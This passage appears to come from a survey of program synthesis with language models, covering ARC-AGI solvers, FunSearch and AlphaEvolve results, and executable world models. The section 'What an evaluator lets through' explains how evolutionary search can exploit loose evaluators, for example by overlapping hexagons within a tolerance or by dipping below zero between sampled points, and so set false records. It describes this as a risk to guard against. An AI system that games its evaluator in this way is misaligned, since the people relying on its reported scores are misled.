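The search starts with 30 candidate instructions. For each one, a separate run of the model, called a sub-agent, applies the instruction to the demonstration inputs, and the system compares the resulting grids with the correct outputs. If no instruction gets every demonstration right, the model revises each of the best five using a display of the cells that instruction got wrong. If that also fails, the model receives the five best instructions together and writes five new ones that combine their strengths. The system tries at most 40 instructions per task.

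On ARC-AGI-1, Berman reports a score of 79.6%, which is 2.5 points above Pang's, at more than three times the price ($8.42 per task). On ARC-AGI-2, Berman reports 29.4%, which is 3.4 points above Pang's score, or about four more tasks out of 120. These differences are too small to show that English is a better language than Python for solving the puzzles.

It is not certain which tasks these scores cover. Trelis says in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* that Pang and Berman scored in the high 20s on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. But Berman presents his score as a record, and Chollet and colleagues write that ARC Prize reports record scores only on the semi-private and private sets.

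The move to English made rules easier to write and read. For the task with the pink rectangles, an instruction could be "Put a green border one cell wide around each rectangle and fill its holes with yellow." Someone who can't program can understand this at once. A Python program has to define what a rectangle is, how to find the background, and which cells count as a hole, while an English instruction can leave these details to the reader's common sense. This helps when the rule depends on how a shape looks.

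But a model now has to supply the common sense. Berman notes that Python functions "are deterministic and testable". They give the same output every time, and a computer can test one in a fraction of a second. A model has to interpret an English instruction, and may interpret it differently from one run to the next. Testing each of 40 instructions on three demonstration pairs takes 120 model runs, in addition to the runs that write the instructions.

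English instructions also make test results harder to interpret. A Python program that reproduces a demonstration contains everything needed to do so, but a sub-agent that reproduces it from an English instruction may have filled a gap in the instruction with a good guess. If the sub-agent produces the wrong grid, either the rule or the sub-agent's work may be at fault. The score depends on both the instruction and the model, so a weaker model could fail with the same instruction. Trelis says that the English approach didn't work with models weaker than Grok-4.

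English instructions can also contain false statements about the grid. Berman has more than 100,000 records of models reasoning about ARC tasks. He describes cases where a model confidently calls a plainly asymmetrical object symmetrical and fails to identify the mistake even after a correction. In Python, a line that compares a shape with its mirror image would show whether it is symmetrical.

Later results cast doubt on Berman's claim that Python "hits a wall" on ARC-AGI-2. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) reports 95% for a system that evolves code with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Confluence Labs, a start-up that also has language models write programs, claims 97.9% on the public evaluation set at $11.77 per task. These are the companies' own figures, and both companies used newer models than Berman had, but the results suggest that the difficulty in 2025 came more from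 the models than from Python.

### How much a refinement loop adds

The same models' scores with and without a loop show how much it added at each stage.

| Model | Benchmark | Model alone | With sampling or refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 5% | 43% (Greenblatt, Python) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | ARC-AGI-1 | 14% | 53.6% (Berman, Python) |
| Grok-4 | ARC-AGI-1 | 66.7% | 77.1% (Pang, Python); 79.6% (Berman, English) |
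| Grok-4 | ARC-AGI-2 | 16.0% | 26.0% (Pang, Python); 29.4% (Berman, English) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | 54% (Poetiq) |

The last row comes from Chollet and colleagues, who tested software that the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro. The software raised the score by 23 points, but each task cost $31 instead of $0.81, about 38 times as much.

On ARC-AGI-1, the loop multiplied the older models' scores but raised Grok-4's by only about a fifth. A model that usually finds the rule unaided gains less from a check. Imbue says its method doubles or triples the scores of cheap models and reaches 34% on ARC-AGI-2 with models whose weights are public, which it calls a record for such models. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it claims only that its results are comparable to those of the best closed models.

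None of these rows compares methods at equal budgets. A fair test would give the model that answers directly as many attempts as the loop gets, and take a vote among its answers. Without that test, the table shows that checking and revision help, but not that the answer has to be a program.

### Who won the contests

Direct prediction won the official contests on Kaggle. In 2024, the ARChitects took first prize with 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1's private tasks. MindsAI scored 55.5% but couldn't win because it didn't publish its code. In 2025, NVARC won with 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2, followed by the ARChitects in second place and MindsAI in third.

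Both winners used test-time training, which briefly trains the network on each new task's demonstrations before it predicts the answer. The weights adapt to the task's rule, but this doesn't produce a readable version of the rule. NVARC also relied heavily on artificial training puzzles.

The contest rules favoured this approach. In 2024, entries had no internet access, which excluded commercial models such as GPT-4o. They also had one graphics processor and less than 12 hours for 100 tasks, or about seven minutes per task, which left little time to sample thousands of programs. Guillermo Barbadillo, who came fifth in 2025, notes in his *Solution Summary*, published under the pen name ironbar, that the top Kaggle entries of 2024 adapted to new tasks by learning, while the best systems on the semi-private leaderboard, where commercial models were allowed, relied on search.

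NVARC was also much cheaper than the systems that write programs. It cost $0.20 per task, about a twentieth of what Pang's system cost on ARC-AGI-2, and scored only two points lower. The two scores may come from different test sets, but the sets would have to differ greatly in difficulty to change the conclusion about cost.

General reasoning models then overtook both groups. These models work through a problem in a long text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 at $200 per task, two weeks after Berman's 53.6%. By December 2025, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 for Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20 per task, better and cheaper than Pang's result. GPT-5.6 passed 90% in 2026.

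Some of this progress may come from familiarity with the puzzles. ARC Prize gives models the grids as arrays of numbers and doesn't mention ARC or any colours. Yet Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. Chollet and colleagues take this as strong evidence that ARC data is well represented in the model. They can't tell whether this was deliberate or how much it raised the score.

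A model can know the colour code without knowing the answers to hidden tasks. However, the public tasks and their solutions are all over the internet, and a model could learn from them both the code and the kinds of rule ARC's designers like. That knowledge would help it with similar hidden tasks. It would help a model that writes programs just as much, so those models' scores need the same caution. Confluence Labs' figure needs more caution, because the public evaluation tasks are themselves on the internet.

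The 2026 ARC Prize contest again bars commercial models because entries have no internet access. Submissions close on 2 November 2026, and results are due on 4 December.

### Is a chain of thought a program?

Chollet had argued since 2019 that ARC called for program synthesis, and in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* he explained how deep learning could supply the missing part. He argued that adapting to a new task requires a stock of reusable functions and the ability to combine them into a new program. Language models have more than enough functions, but he thought they had long lacked the ability to combine them, because even GPT-4o scored far below what simple enumeration had reached on ARC years earlier.

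Greenblatt's result fits this argument well. GPT-4o generated good candidate programs and the search found the correct ones among them, much as DreamCoder's network and search had done on a smaller scale.

Chollet believes that OpenAI's reasoning models, beginning with o1, close the gap without Python. Chollet and colleagues describe a chain of thought as a natural-language program that transforms one internal state of the model into another. On this view, a model that tries an idea, finds that it conflicts with the examples and starts again is searching for a program. They cite chains of thought that do this, including one in which Claude Opus 4.5 re-examines a puzzle because its solution may not satisfy all the constraints. They note that models write longer chains of thought at higher reasoning settings. Barbadillo likewise describes o3 as searching a space of natural-language programs.

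The description is useful, but it uses the word "program" loosely. Unlike Python code, a chain of thought usually mixes the rule with failed ideas and calculations about particular cells, and only a model can carry it out. Berman's instructions contain a rule that a person could extract and test, but a chain of thought may not.

Length is also a problem for treating reasoning text as a program. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000, more than 1,400 times as many. The longer text is mostly a record of the search, so its length is a poor measure of how simple the rule is. It would also take a person many hours to read.

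A different objection is that NVARC adapted to new tasks through test-time training, which adjusts the model's weights, without searching through programs in any language. Chollet and colleagues also count this as a refinement loop, with the weights as the program. The theory then covers all the successful systems, but if a set of weights is a program, reasoning with programs no longer implies that anyone can read the reasoning.

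ARC Prize also became more guarded about reasoning models. By the end of 2025, it held that they work reliably only where the underlying model has enough knowledge of the subject and something can check the answers. It argued that people's reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way. So the models may recombine what they know, as Chollet's argument requires, but still within limits set by their training.

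Based on their comparison, Li and colleagues also doubt that better program search or more training data for direct predictors would be enough. They propose programs whose primitives are neural networks. Such a program could use a network to classify each shape as more horizontal than vertical or not, and ordinary code to count the ones that are. A reader could follow the program's outline but would have to take the networks' classifications on trust.

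### Working back from wrong answers to rules

When a model outputs only a grid, researchers can still look for a program that would have produced it. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) did this for wrong answers, which are more informative than correct ones because many different mistakes are possible. They used answers from more than 1,700 people and two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B.

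For each wrong answer, the researchers started with a correct program for the task in Hodel's language. They gave a language model the program and the wrong answer, and it proposed changes to at most eight lines that might make the program produce that answer. They ran each altered program and kept it only if it reproduced the wrong answer, allowing a mismatch of up to two cells in larger grids.

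In one task, the solver should colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red. This rule fits the first two demonstrations but not the third, so people who gave this answer probably stopped checking too soon.

The method found a program for 49% of the human errors it covered and 51% to 63% of the models' errors, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. An exhaustive search through more than 16 million single-line changes explained about half as many human errors on the training tasks.

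The programs for errors tended to be simpler than the correct ones. On the training tasks, the programs for human errors were 19% shorter than the originals. Because editing tends to shorten a program anyway, LeGris and colleagues ran the same procedure on correct answers, and those programs shrank by only 5%. GPT-OSS-120B's error programs were also shorter when it reasoned less. Both people and models seem to use simpler rules when the right one takes more effort to find.

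About 21% of the human errors for which the method found a program matched a simpler rule that reproduced some but not all of the demonstrations. These rules fitted the first demonstrations more often than the last, as one would expect if people form a rule early and check it against the demonstrations in order. Another possible explanation, according to LeGris and colleagues, is that task designers put the simpler examples first.

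Another 1.7% matched a rule that reproduced every demonstration but still gave the wrong answer. The figure was 6.7% for Qwen3.5-27B on tasks that people and all the models sometimes got wrong. These answers are wrong only because the task's designer had a different rule in mind. The same problem arises with the 9% of Li and colleagues' programs that passed every check and then failed.

A program that reproduces an answer may not be the rule that produced it. LeGris and colleagues found a median of two different programs that reproduced each human error. They also tested the method on errors they had generated by altering correct programs. It recovered the exact altered program only 62% to 65% of the time, although with enough edits allowed it found a program that reproduced the error in nearly every case. When a real person or model makes the error, the original program isn't available for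 comparison. By Lipton's distinction, these programs are post-hoc explanations, whereas the Python that Pang's solver runs computes its answer.

The method is also biased toward simple mistakes. It can replace lines of the correct program but can't add any, so it will tend to miss errors in which people or models made the rule more complicated than it was. Those cases may be among the half of the errors that remain unexplained, along with answers that followed no consistent rule.

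## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: evolving programs against an automatic score

Google DeepMind built FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve for problems in mathematics and engineering where nobody knows the best answer, but a computer can easily tell which of two answers is better. Like Berman's first ARC solver, both systems use a language model to revise the better programs in a population. Unlike ARC puzzles, these problems have no known correct outputs to compare with, so an evaluator gives each program a score, and the goal is to find a program that scores as high as possible.

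### How FunSearch works

In 2023, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues presented FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The user supplies an evaluator and a skeleton, which is a complete program except for one placeholder function. FunSearch rewrites only that function.

When the task is to build a large set of points that obeys some rule, the skeleton is a greedy algorithm. It scores every point with a function named `priority`, then goes through the points from highest score to lowest and adds each one unless that would break the rule. Every set it builds is therefore valid, whatever scores `priority` returns. At the start, `priority` returns 0 for every point. Romera-Paredes and colleagues concede that a fixed skeleton may rule out some good programs, but they got better results with it because the model had to write only the hard part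 and so had fewer chances to make mistakes.

FunSearch then repeats three steps.

1. It picks one of several separate populations, which the researchers call islands, and draws two programs from it. It favours programs with high scores and, among those with the same scores, short ones.
2. It puts the two programs in a prompt as `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`, with the lower-scoring one first, and adds the heading of an empty function, `priority_v2`. The language model writes the rest.
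3. The evaluator runs the new program. FunSearch discards it if it crashes, takes too long or produces something invalid, and otherwise stores it on the same island.

Including two programs in the prompt shows the model what changed between a worse version and a better one. Prompting with one program worked less well, and including more than two added little. FunSearch uses islands because a population can get stuck on a program that no small change improves. Every four hours, it clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from one of the surviving islands.

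FunSearch used Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 for writing code, without further training. The researchers drew about a million samples from it to get their results. They don't think it used much knowledge of the problems, and describe it as a source of varied programs with "occasionally interesting ideas".

### Larger cap sets

The best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of points, no three on a line, in a grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 and lines that leave one side come back in on the opposite side. Three different points are on a line exactly when their values in each coordinate add up to a multiple of 3.

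In two dimensions there are nine points and twelve lines. The points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. For example, (0,0), (0,1) and (1,1) add up to (1,2), so they are not on a line, and neither are the other three triples. No fifth point can be added to this set. Adding (2,2) would complete a line with (0,0) and (1,1), because the three add up to (3,3), and each of the other four points would also complete a line. The largest possible cap set in two dimensions has four points.

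The greedy skeleton also finds these four points if `priority` is constant and it takes tied points in dictionary order. In eight dimensions, the same procedure picks the 2^8 = 256 points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. FunSearch's task is to find a better order.

| Dimensions | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known cap set before FunSearch | 9 | 20 | 45 | 112 | 236 | 496 |
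| FunSearch | 9 | 20 | 45 | 112 | 236 | 512 |

Mathematicians know the maximum size of a cap set, a set of grid points with no three in a line, only up to six dimensions. The eight-dimensional grid has 6,561 points, far too many to check every possible set. FunSearch raised the record for that grid from 496 points to 512, though only 4 of 140 runs produced a set that large.

### What mathematicians learned from the code

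The function behind the 512-point set has about thirty lines. Several compare entries at mirrored positions, as in `if el[1] == el[-1]`, where `el[-1]` is the last entry of the point. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call such a match a reflection, and they used the idea to write a direct construction of the set by hand, using four groups of 128 points.

One group contains the points that have no zeros and at least two reflections out of a possible three. A person can check that it has 128 points, because there are 2^8 = 256 points without zeros, each mirrored pair matches in half of them, and at least two of the three pairs match in half of them. The other groups are less tidy because they depend on lists of which positions may be zero, one of which has sixteen entries. Anyone can run the construction and confirm that it works, but they cannot tell from the lists why these positions are the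 right ones.

In a 2026 talk, Omar Fawzi, one of the researchers, showed a raw list of points beside a program that generates them. On the slide, from a set titled *FunSearch*, the program is marked "simplified by hand". This matters for the claim of readability because the evolved function only ranks the points, and the greedy algorithm then decides which ones get in. Nobody can tell from the function alone what the set looks like, so people had to work that out.

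A second result is better evidence that the code itself was worth reading. For large n, the largest cap set in n dimensions has roughly C^n points, and before FunSearch mathematicians knew that C was between 2.2180 and 2.756. One way to raise the lower bound is to find a large "admissible set", a recipe for combining small cap sets into bigger ones. FunSearch evolved a `priority` function for admissible sets with 12 coordinates, which raised the bound to 2.2184. The function is a list of rules that subtract from a point's score. One subtracts 6.3 whenever an entry is 2 and the entries four and eight places before it are both 1.

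This rule compares entries four places apart. Python counts negative positions back from the end of a list, so in a list of 12, three steps of four return to the starting position. The positions therefore form four groups of three, such as 0, 4 and 8. Every rule in the function treats the three positions in a group alike, so rotating the entries within a group leaves the score unchanged.

The researchers noticed this and confirmed that the admissible set had the same symmetry. They then had FunSearch look only for symmetric sets. There are far fewer of these, so it could handle 15 and then 24 coordinates, and the bound rose to 2.2202. This was the largest improvement in 20 years, though it is still far below 2.756. Nobody explained the 6.3, but the researchers didn't need an explanation to find the symmetry, because they could see it from which entries the code compared. It would have been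 much harder to spot in a list of vectors.

Alhussein Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023), in DeepMind's announcement, *FunSearch*, present this as a general advantage of searching for programs. They quote the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, a co-author of the paper, on the solutions: "When I study them, I learn something". Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, calls the excitement unwarranted and the contribution to mathematics not unusually great. This criticism concerns the importance of the results, so the symmetry example is still a case where reading a program led to a better one.

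### What AlphaEvolve changes

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare their system with FunSearch as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | One Python function, usually 10 to 20 lines | Whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to score a program | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |
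| Number of scores | One | Several |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, their results, instructions and background reading |

AlphaEvolve used two Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. Tracking several scores often helped even when the user cared about only one. Novikov and colleagues suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to work differently, which gives the models more varied programs to build on. A user can also have a language model grade each program for simplicity and count the grade as a score, which makes readability, as judged by that model, part of the goal.

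FunSearch's cap-set programs build a mathematical object directly, whereas AlphaEvolve's mathematical programs usually search for one, which is the biggest change for someone reading them. Each AlphaEvolve program receives the best object found so far and a time limit, such as 1,000 seconds, and tries to improve on it. This makes good use of a slow language model, because one call can produce a program that tests millions of candidates. But the final object may come from a chain of different programs, each starting where the last one stopped, and reading any one of them won't explain why the object has its shape.

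### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The schoolbook method uses 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed that two 2 × 2 matrices need only 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve's result the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. They note that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but those can't be applied to blocks of larger matrices, as Strassen's can.

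AlphaEvolve began with a standard optimiser that adjusts a table of numbers until it describes a correct method. Over 15 rounds of changes, it added random noise, a penalty for entries that aren't whole or half numbers, and a limit on large values that tightens and loosens in cycles. The result is a long program full of tuned settings. The 48 multiplications it found are easy to check with algebra, without understanding the program, but neither the program nor the multiplications show why 48 is enough.

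### A scheduling rule that fits on one line

Google also used an early version of AlphaEvolve to decide which machine in its data centres should run each job. A job needs both processor capacity and memory. If a machine runs out of memory first, its remaining processor capacity is stranded. The evolved rule gives each machine a score, and the scheduler prefers the machine with the highest:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

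Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. If a job would take half of each, the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. If it would take 80% of the processor capacity and 20% of the memory, the score is −5.25. The sum of the last two terms is smallest when the shares are equal, so the rule avoids using up one resource and leaving the other unused. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room, so a job that would take only 10% of each scores higher, at −2.2.

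The code calls the two shares `cpu_residual` and `mem_residual`, although a residual is normally what is left over. Someone who trusted the names would conclude that the rule prefers machines the job would nearly fill, when it does the opposite. The rule is short enough that a reader can discover the mismatch in a minute.

Novikov and colleagues report that the scheduling rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources across all its data centres. They chose this code over a neural policy trained by trial and error (deep reinforcement learning) because it performed better and because engineers could more easily interpret, debug, predict and deploy it. The rule only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found able to run a job, so a bad ranking could waste capacity but couldn't send the job to a machine that can't run it.

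This is Google's account of its own system, but it directly compares a program with a neural network that acts without one, and the program did better on both performance and readability. The formula doesn't show why these four terms, with equal weights, suit Google's jobs. The evidence that they do came from a simulator and then from measurements in the data centres.

### The survey of 67 problems

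Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues, 2025) extended the list to 67 problems. It reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known solutions in most cases, improved on them in several, and fell short in others.

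When AlphaEvolve only matches a known result, that result may already be the best possible. Many of its improvements are small. In 11 dimensions, it arranged 593 spheres so that they all touch a central one, where the record had been 592. It lowered a bound in a problem of Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Georgiev and colleagues accept that experts could probably have matched some of the results with conventional methods. They see scale as the main advantage, because setting up a problem took no more than a few hours on average. In *math discovery at scale*, Tao describes AlphaEvolve as a variant of the traditional tools that look for the highest or lowest value of a given score.

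They used AlphaEvolve in two ways, and the outputs differ greatly in readability. In what they call search mode, the evolved programs look for one good object, as in the matrix example, and they write that these programs can't easily be interpreted. Some of the objects are easier to interpret, and one, for a problem about arithmetic Kakeya sets, inspired a paper by Tao. A human reader can learn little from others, such as AlphaEvolve's best solution for one inequality, which is an irregular function with 50,000 steps.

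In AlphaEvolve's generalizer mode, the program must solve the problem for any size n, and the evaluator scores it on a range of sizes. This is harder, but it produced some of AlphaEvolve's most exciting results. A program that must work for every size can't just store one lucky arrangement, so it has to contain some kind of rule. For a problem about Nikodym sets, the rule inspired another paper by Tao.

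AlphaEvolve found a general construction for the finite field Kakeya problem, which asks how small a set of grid points can be if it contains a line in every direction. Another AI system, Google's Deep Think, was the first to explain the program. It proved that the construction works and derived a formula for its size. A third system, AlphaProof, then translated the proof into Lean so that a computer could check it. The proof is important because scoring a program on some sizes can't show that it works for all of them.

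### What an evaluator lets through

Georgiev and colleagues say the choice of verifier (their word for the evaluator) is critical. The search keeps whatever scores well, even if it isn't what the user wanted, so it favors programs that exploit gaps in the evaluator.

In packing problems, even a small tolerance in the evaluator can let a program set a false record. One task is to fit 12 hexagons of side 1 into the smallest possible larger hexagon. *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) reports best side lengths of 3.9419 for AlphaEvolve, 3.9417 for commercial optimisation software and 3.9416 for its own system. If an evaluator ignored overlaps smaller than 0.001 to allow for rounding errors, a program could beat all three results by overlapping the hexagons slightly. Its code need not look like cheating, since any optimiser that packs the shapes as tightly as the test allows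 would do the same. Similarly, if a function must never be negative but the evaluator checks it at only a thousand points, the search can score better with functions that dip below zero between those points.

Exact checks close gaps like these. In the matrix problem, the evaluator rounds every entry to a whole or half number before testing the method, so an approximate solution can't pass. Where an exact check isn't available, people have to look at the code. AlphaEvolve sped up part of a language model's attention calculation by 32%. The evaluator compared the new code with the old on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the new code was correct for all inputs.

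An evaluator can also be accurate but too narrow. Kravatskiy and colleagues used GigaEvo, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, to evolve a program for packing 11 hexagons. When they ran it on 12, the hexagons overlapped.

### Can experts read the bin-packing rules?

Bin packing is the most thorough test of whether people can understand evolved programs. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. The usual rule, best fit, puts each item in the bin where it leaves the least space.

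FunSearch evolved functions that score the bins, and these beat best fit on every test that Romera-Paredes and colleagues report. The most striking result was with 100,000 items, where FunSearch used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for best fit. The researchers say the programs FunSearch produces tend to be interpretable. They also noticed that several of the bin-packing rules use the tightest bin only if the fit is very tight and otherwise choose a bin with more room.

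In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) examined two of these rules, c12 and c14, and a third from a later system, EoH (Evolution of Heuristics). Both work on scheduling, so the programs should be clear to readers like them.

Herrmann and Pallez could explain c12, which is a list of eleven conditions on how much space an item would leave in a bin. Bins hold 150 units and items are between 20 and 100. Suppose an item of size 40 arrives when one bin has 55 units left and another has 70. Best fit chooses the first and leaves 15 units, which no later item can use because every item is at least 20. c12 chooses the second and leaves 30, which a later item may fill. If a third bin had 44 units left, c12 would choose that one and waste only 4. Herrmann and Pallez also found that ten of the lines never affect a decision, because they cover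 bins that would have between 7 and 21 units left, and c12 always chooses an empty bin over these.

c14 was much harder, although it is only a few lines long. It first gives each bin a score that depends on the item size s, the space b left in the bin and the maximum capacity c:

(b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³

It then reverses the sign unless the item fits exactly. Finally, it subtracts from each bin's score the score of the previous bin in the list. A reader can do each step with a calculator, but the order of the bins in the list has no obvious connection with where an item should go. Herrmann and Pallez write that from the subtraction on, they could no longer interpret the rule from its code.

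They instead ran c14 on 50,000 items and compared each decision with that of worst fit, which puts each item in the emptiest bin already in use. c14 usually made the same choice, except that it opened a new bin when the item would leave less than about 20 units free. That threshold is central to the rule but appears nowhere in the code. Their description still only approximates c14's behavior. They point out that they could have studied a neural network in the same way.

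EoH's rule combines exponentials, a square root and a special case for bins with a lot of space, and the EoH team also found it hard to explain. A comment in the code describes the special case as a penalty for large bins, but the code adds 0.5 to their scores, which favors them because the item goes to the bin with the highest score. LILO's generated descriptions have the same problem, and here a reader has to do the arithmetic to notice it.

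Herrmann and Pallez then wrote a simpler rule with two thresholds, a and b.

- If the item would leave at most a units in some bin, use the bin with the tightest fit.
- Otherwise, use a bin that would have at least b units left.
- If there is no such bin, open a new one.

With a = 5 and b = 24, this rule used 0.71% fewer bins than c12 on average. With a = 1 and b = 21, it used 0.12% fewer than c14 and 0.15% fewer than EoH on the sizes those two were evolved for. Choosing the thresholds took minutes on a laptop. Each distribution of sizes needed new thresholds, but the rule carried over, while the evolved programs did badly when the distribution changed. c12 also does worse than best fit when there are fewer than 90 items, because saving space for later doesn't help when few items remain.

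The simple rule's margins over c14 and EoH are small. But it does at least as well as they do, so the complexity of the evolved programs wasn't needed for their performance, which counts against the claim of readability. It is also hard to defend c14 on the grounds that its code is short.

The audit is a little harsh on FunSearch in other respects. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already described the main idea correctly in 2023, and the two-threshold rule makes it precise. Herrmann and Pallez admit that knowing something better than best fit existed may have helped them. They add that they found no earlier work on these distributions, so beating best fit on them was not progress on an established open problem. They also apply a demanding test, whether someone who looked at the code could have predicted that it would beat best fit, and conclude that c14 and EoH fail it. By Lipton's criteria,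 c14 is close to simulatable for a few bins, but it isn't decomposable, because no one could state what its last step means.

### What evolution adds to sampling

A language model that writes thousands of programs will sometimes write a good one by luck. To test whether evolution improves on luck, Novikov and colleagues ran a version of AlphaEvolve that always gave the model the same starting program. With the same computing budget, this version did clearly worse than the full system on both matrix multiplication and the sphere problem. Each result is an average over three runs using Gemini 2.0 models.

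The 2026 evidence is less direct, but it suggests that evolution has less to improve when newer models write the initial programs. Kravatskiy and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for five initial programs, found them varied and "competitive out of the box", and then evolved them with a cheaper model.

Their main change was to have the model write three functions instead of a complete search program: one that makes a starting arrangement, one that improves an arrangement and one that disturbs it. A fixed loop then alternates between disturbing and improving and keeps any arrangement that is no worse. The table gives the side length for 11 hexagons, where smaller is better.

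| Method | Side length |
|---|---|
| Best human result | 3.9434 |
| AlphaEvolve | 3.9301 |
| GigaEvo, evolving complete programs | 3.9296 |
| Commercial optimisation software, no language model | 3.9249 |
| ImprovEvolve, evolving three functions | 3.9245 |

ImprovEvolve and GigaEvo had the same evolutionary settings and time limits, so the difference between their results comes from the structure that people imposed. That difference is larger than the one between GigaEvo and AlphaEvolve. The result for commercial software also shows that a record set by an evolved program may mostly reflect how little effort others had put into the problem. But ImprovEvolve and GigaEvo both used evolution, so comparing them can't show how much evolution itself contributed. Measuring that would require spending the same budget on programs written from scratch by the newer model.

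The three-part structure also helped readers. The program evolved for 11 hexagons set records for 12, 15 and 16 as well. An expert then replaced its optimiser, softened its early penalties and loosened some limits, and the edited version set records for 14, 17 and 23. Improving a program by changing the right parts is better evidence that someone understands it than a general impression that the code is clear.

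Evolutionary search depends partly on variety. Georgiev and colleagues found that using only the strongest model sometimes gave worse results than mixing in a cheaper, weaker one, perhaps because its suggestions were different. On one easy problem, many runs with the cheap model alone beat the published record for a few dollars. On the harder Nikodym problem, the cheap model didn't find the most elaborate constructions.

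### Problems without a usable score

All of these results depend on an evaluator that is automatic, quick and informative. A problem can fail any of these conditions. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments, because a search tests thousands of programs and running a laboratory experiment for each would take too long.

Other problems have an automatic check that gives too little information. A proof checker only accepts or rejects, so it gives a proof that is one step short the same result as nonsense. Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore considered theorem proving unsuitable for FunSearch. FunSearch is suitable for problems where the aim is to satisfy as many logical conditions as possible, because the number satisfied shows whether a change helped. Georgiev and colleagues likewise found that AlphaEvolve sometimes struggled when the score didn't improve smoothly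 on the way to a solution. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes a benchmark of problems that are hard to solve but have an automatic check.

Even a good score may show only that a solution exists, not that it is the best possible. The 512-point cap set proves that a set of that size exists in eight dimensions, but no program that builds sets can prove that a 513-point set is impossible. A search that stops improving may have reached the maximum or may just be stuck. Showing that nothing better exists takes a proof, as it did for the busy beaver.

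For many questions that people reason about, such as how to explain a historical event or interpret a contract, no procedure reliably scores better answers higher. A language model can grade the answers, but the search would then optimize for that model's grades, and the model is a neural network whose judgements nobody can read as code.

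## Programs as models of an unfamiliar game

AlphaEvolve works only if someone supplies an evaluator, and an agent playing an unfamiliar game doesn't have one. Nobody tells it the rules, so it has to use moves to discover them. But it sees the board before and after each move, and it can use that record to write an executable world model, a program that predicts how an environment will change after each action. The agent checks the program against the moves it has already made, fixes the program where its predictions were wrong, and plans by running it on moves it hasn't made yet.

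### One wrong prediction and its repair

Suppose a game takes place on a row of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6. The player starts in cell 0, a box stands in cell 2, and the only actions are `left` and `right`. The agent goes right once. The player moves to cell 1 and the box stays where it is, so the agent writes this model:

```
def predict(player, box, action):
    step = 1 if action == "right" else -1
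    return player + step, box
```

For a second move to the right, the program predicts that the player and the box will both be in cell 2. In the real game, the player moves to cell 2 and the box moves to cell 3. Only the box's position is wrong, so the agent adds a rule for pushing:

```
def predict(player, box, action):
    step = 1 if action == "right" else -1
    player = player + step
    if player == box:
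        box = box + step
    return player, box
```

The agent replays both moves in the new program, and this time the predictions match the real game. If it guesses that the box belongs on a marked square in cell 5, it can use the program to look for a plan without making a move in the real game. Neither one-move plan works, and of the four two-move plans, only `right, right` moves the box there.

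The repaired program still contains an error. If the box is in cell 6 and the player pushes it again, the program puts it in cell 7, which doesn't exist. Replaying the recorded moves doesn't reveal this because none of them went near the end of the row. The record also fits a rule that moves the box to cell 3 on the second move, whatever the player does. Program induction has the same ambiguity, but here the agent can choose its next example and must use a move to get it. A person who reads the program can spot the missing wall before the agent gets there.

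### From grid worlds to card games

Tang, Key and Ellis built an agent around this cycle in *WorldCoder* (2024). A language model writes the world model in Python and revises it whenever it conflicts with the agent's observations. A program that only has to fit the past gives the agent no reason to explore, so WorldCoder also requires the program to predict that some sequence of actions leads to a reward. If the agent takes those actions and finds no reward, it learns that the program is wrong. On grid games and simulated household tasks, WorldCoder needed less experience than neural networks trained by trial and error. It also needed less computation than agents that ask a language model for every move, because the agent can use a finished program to plan without the language model.

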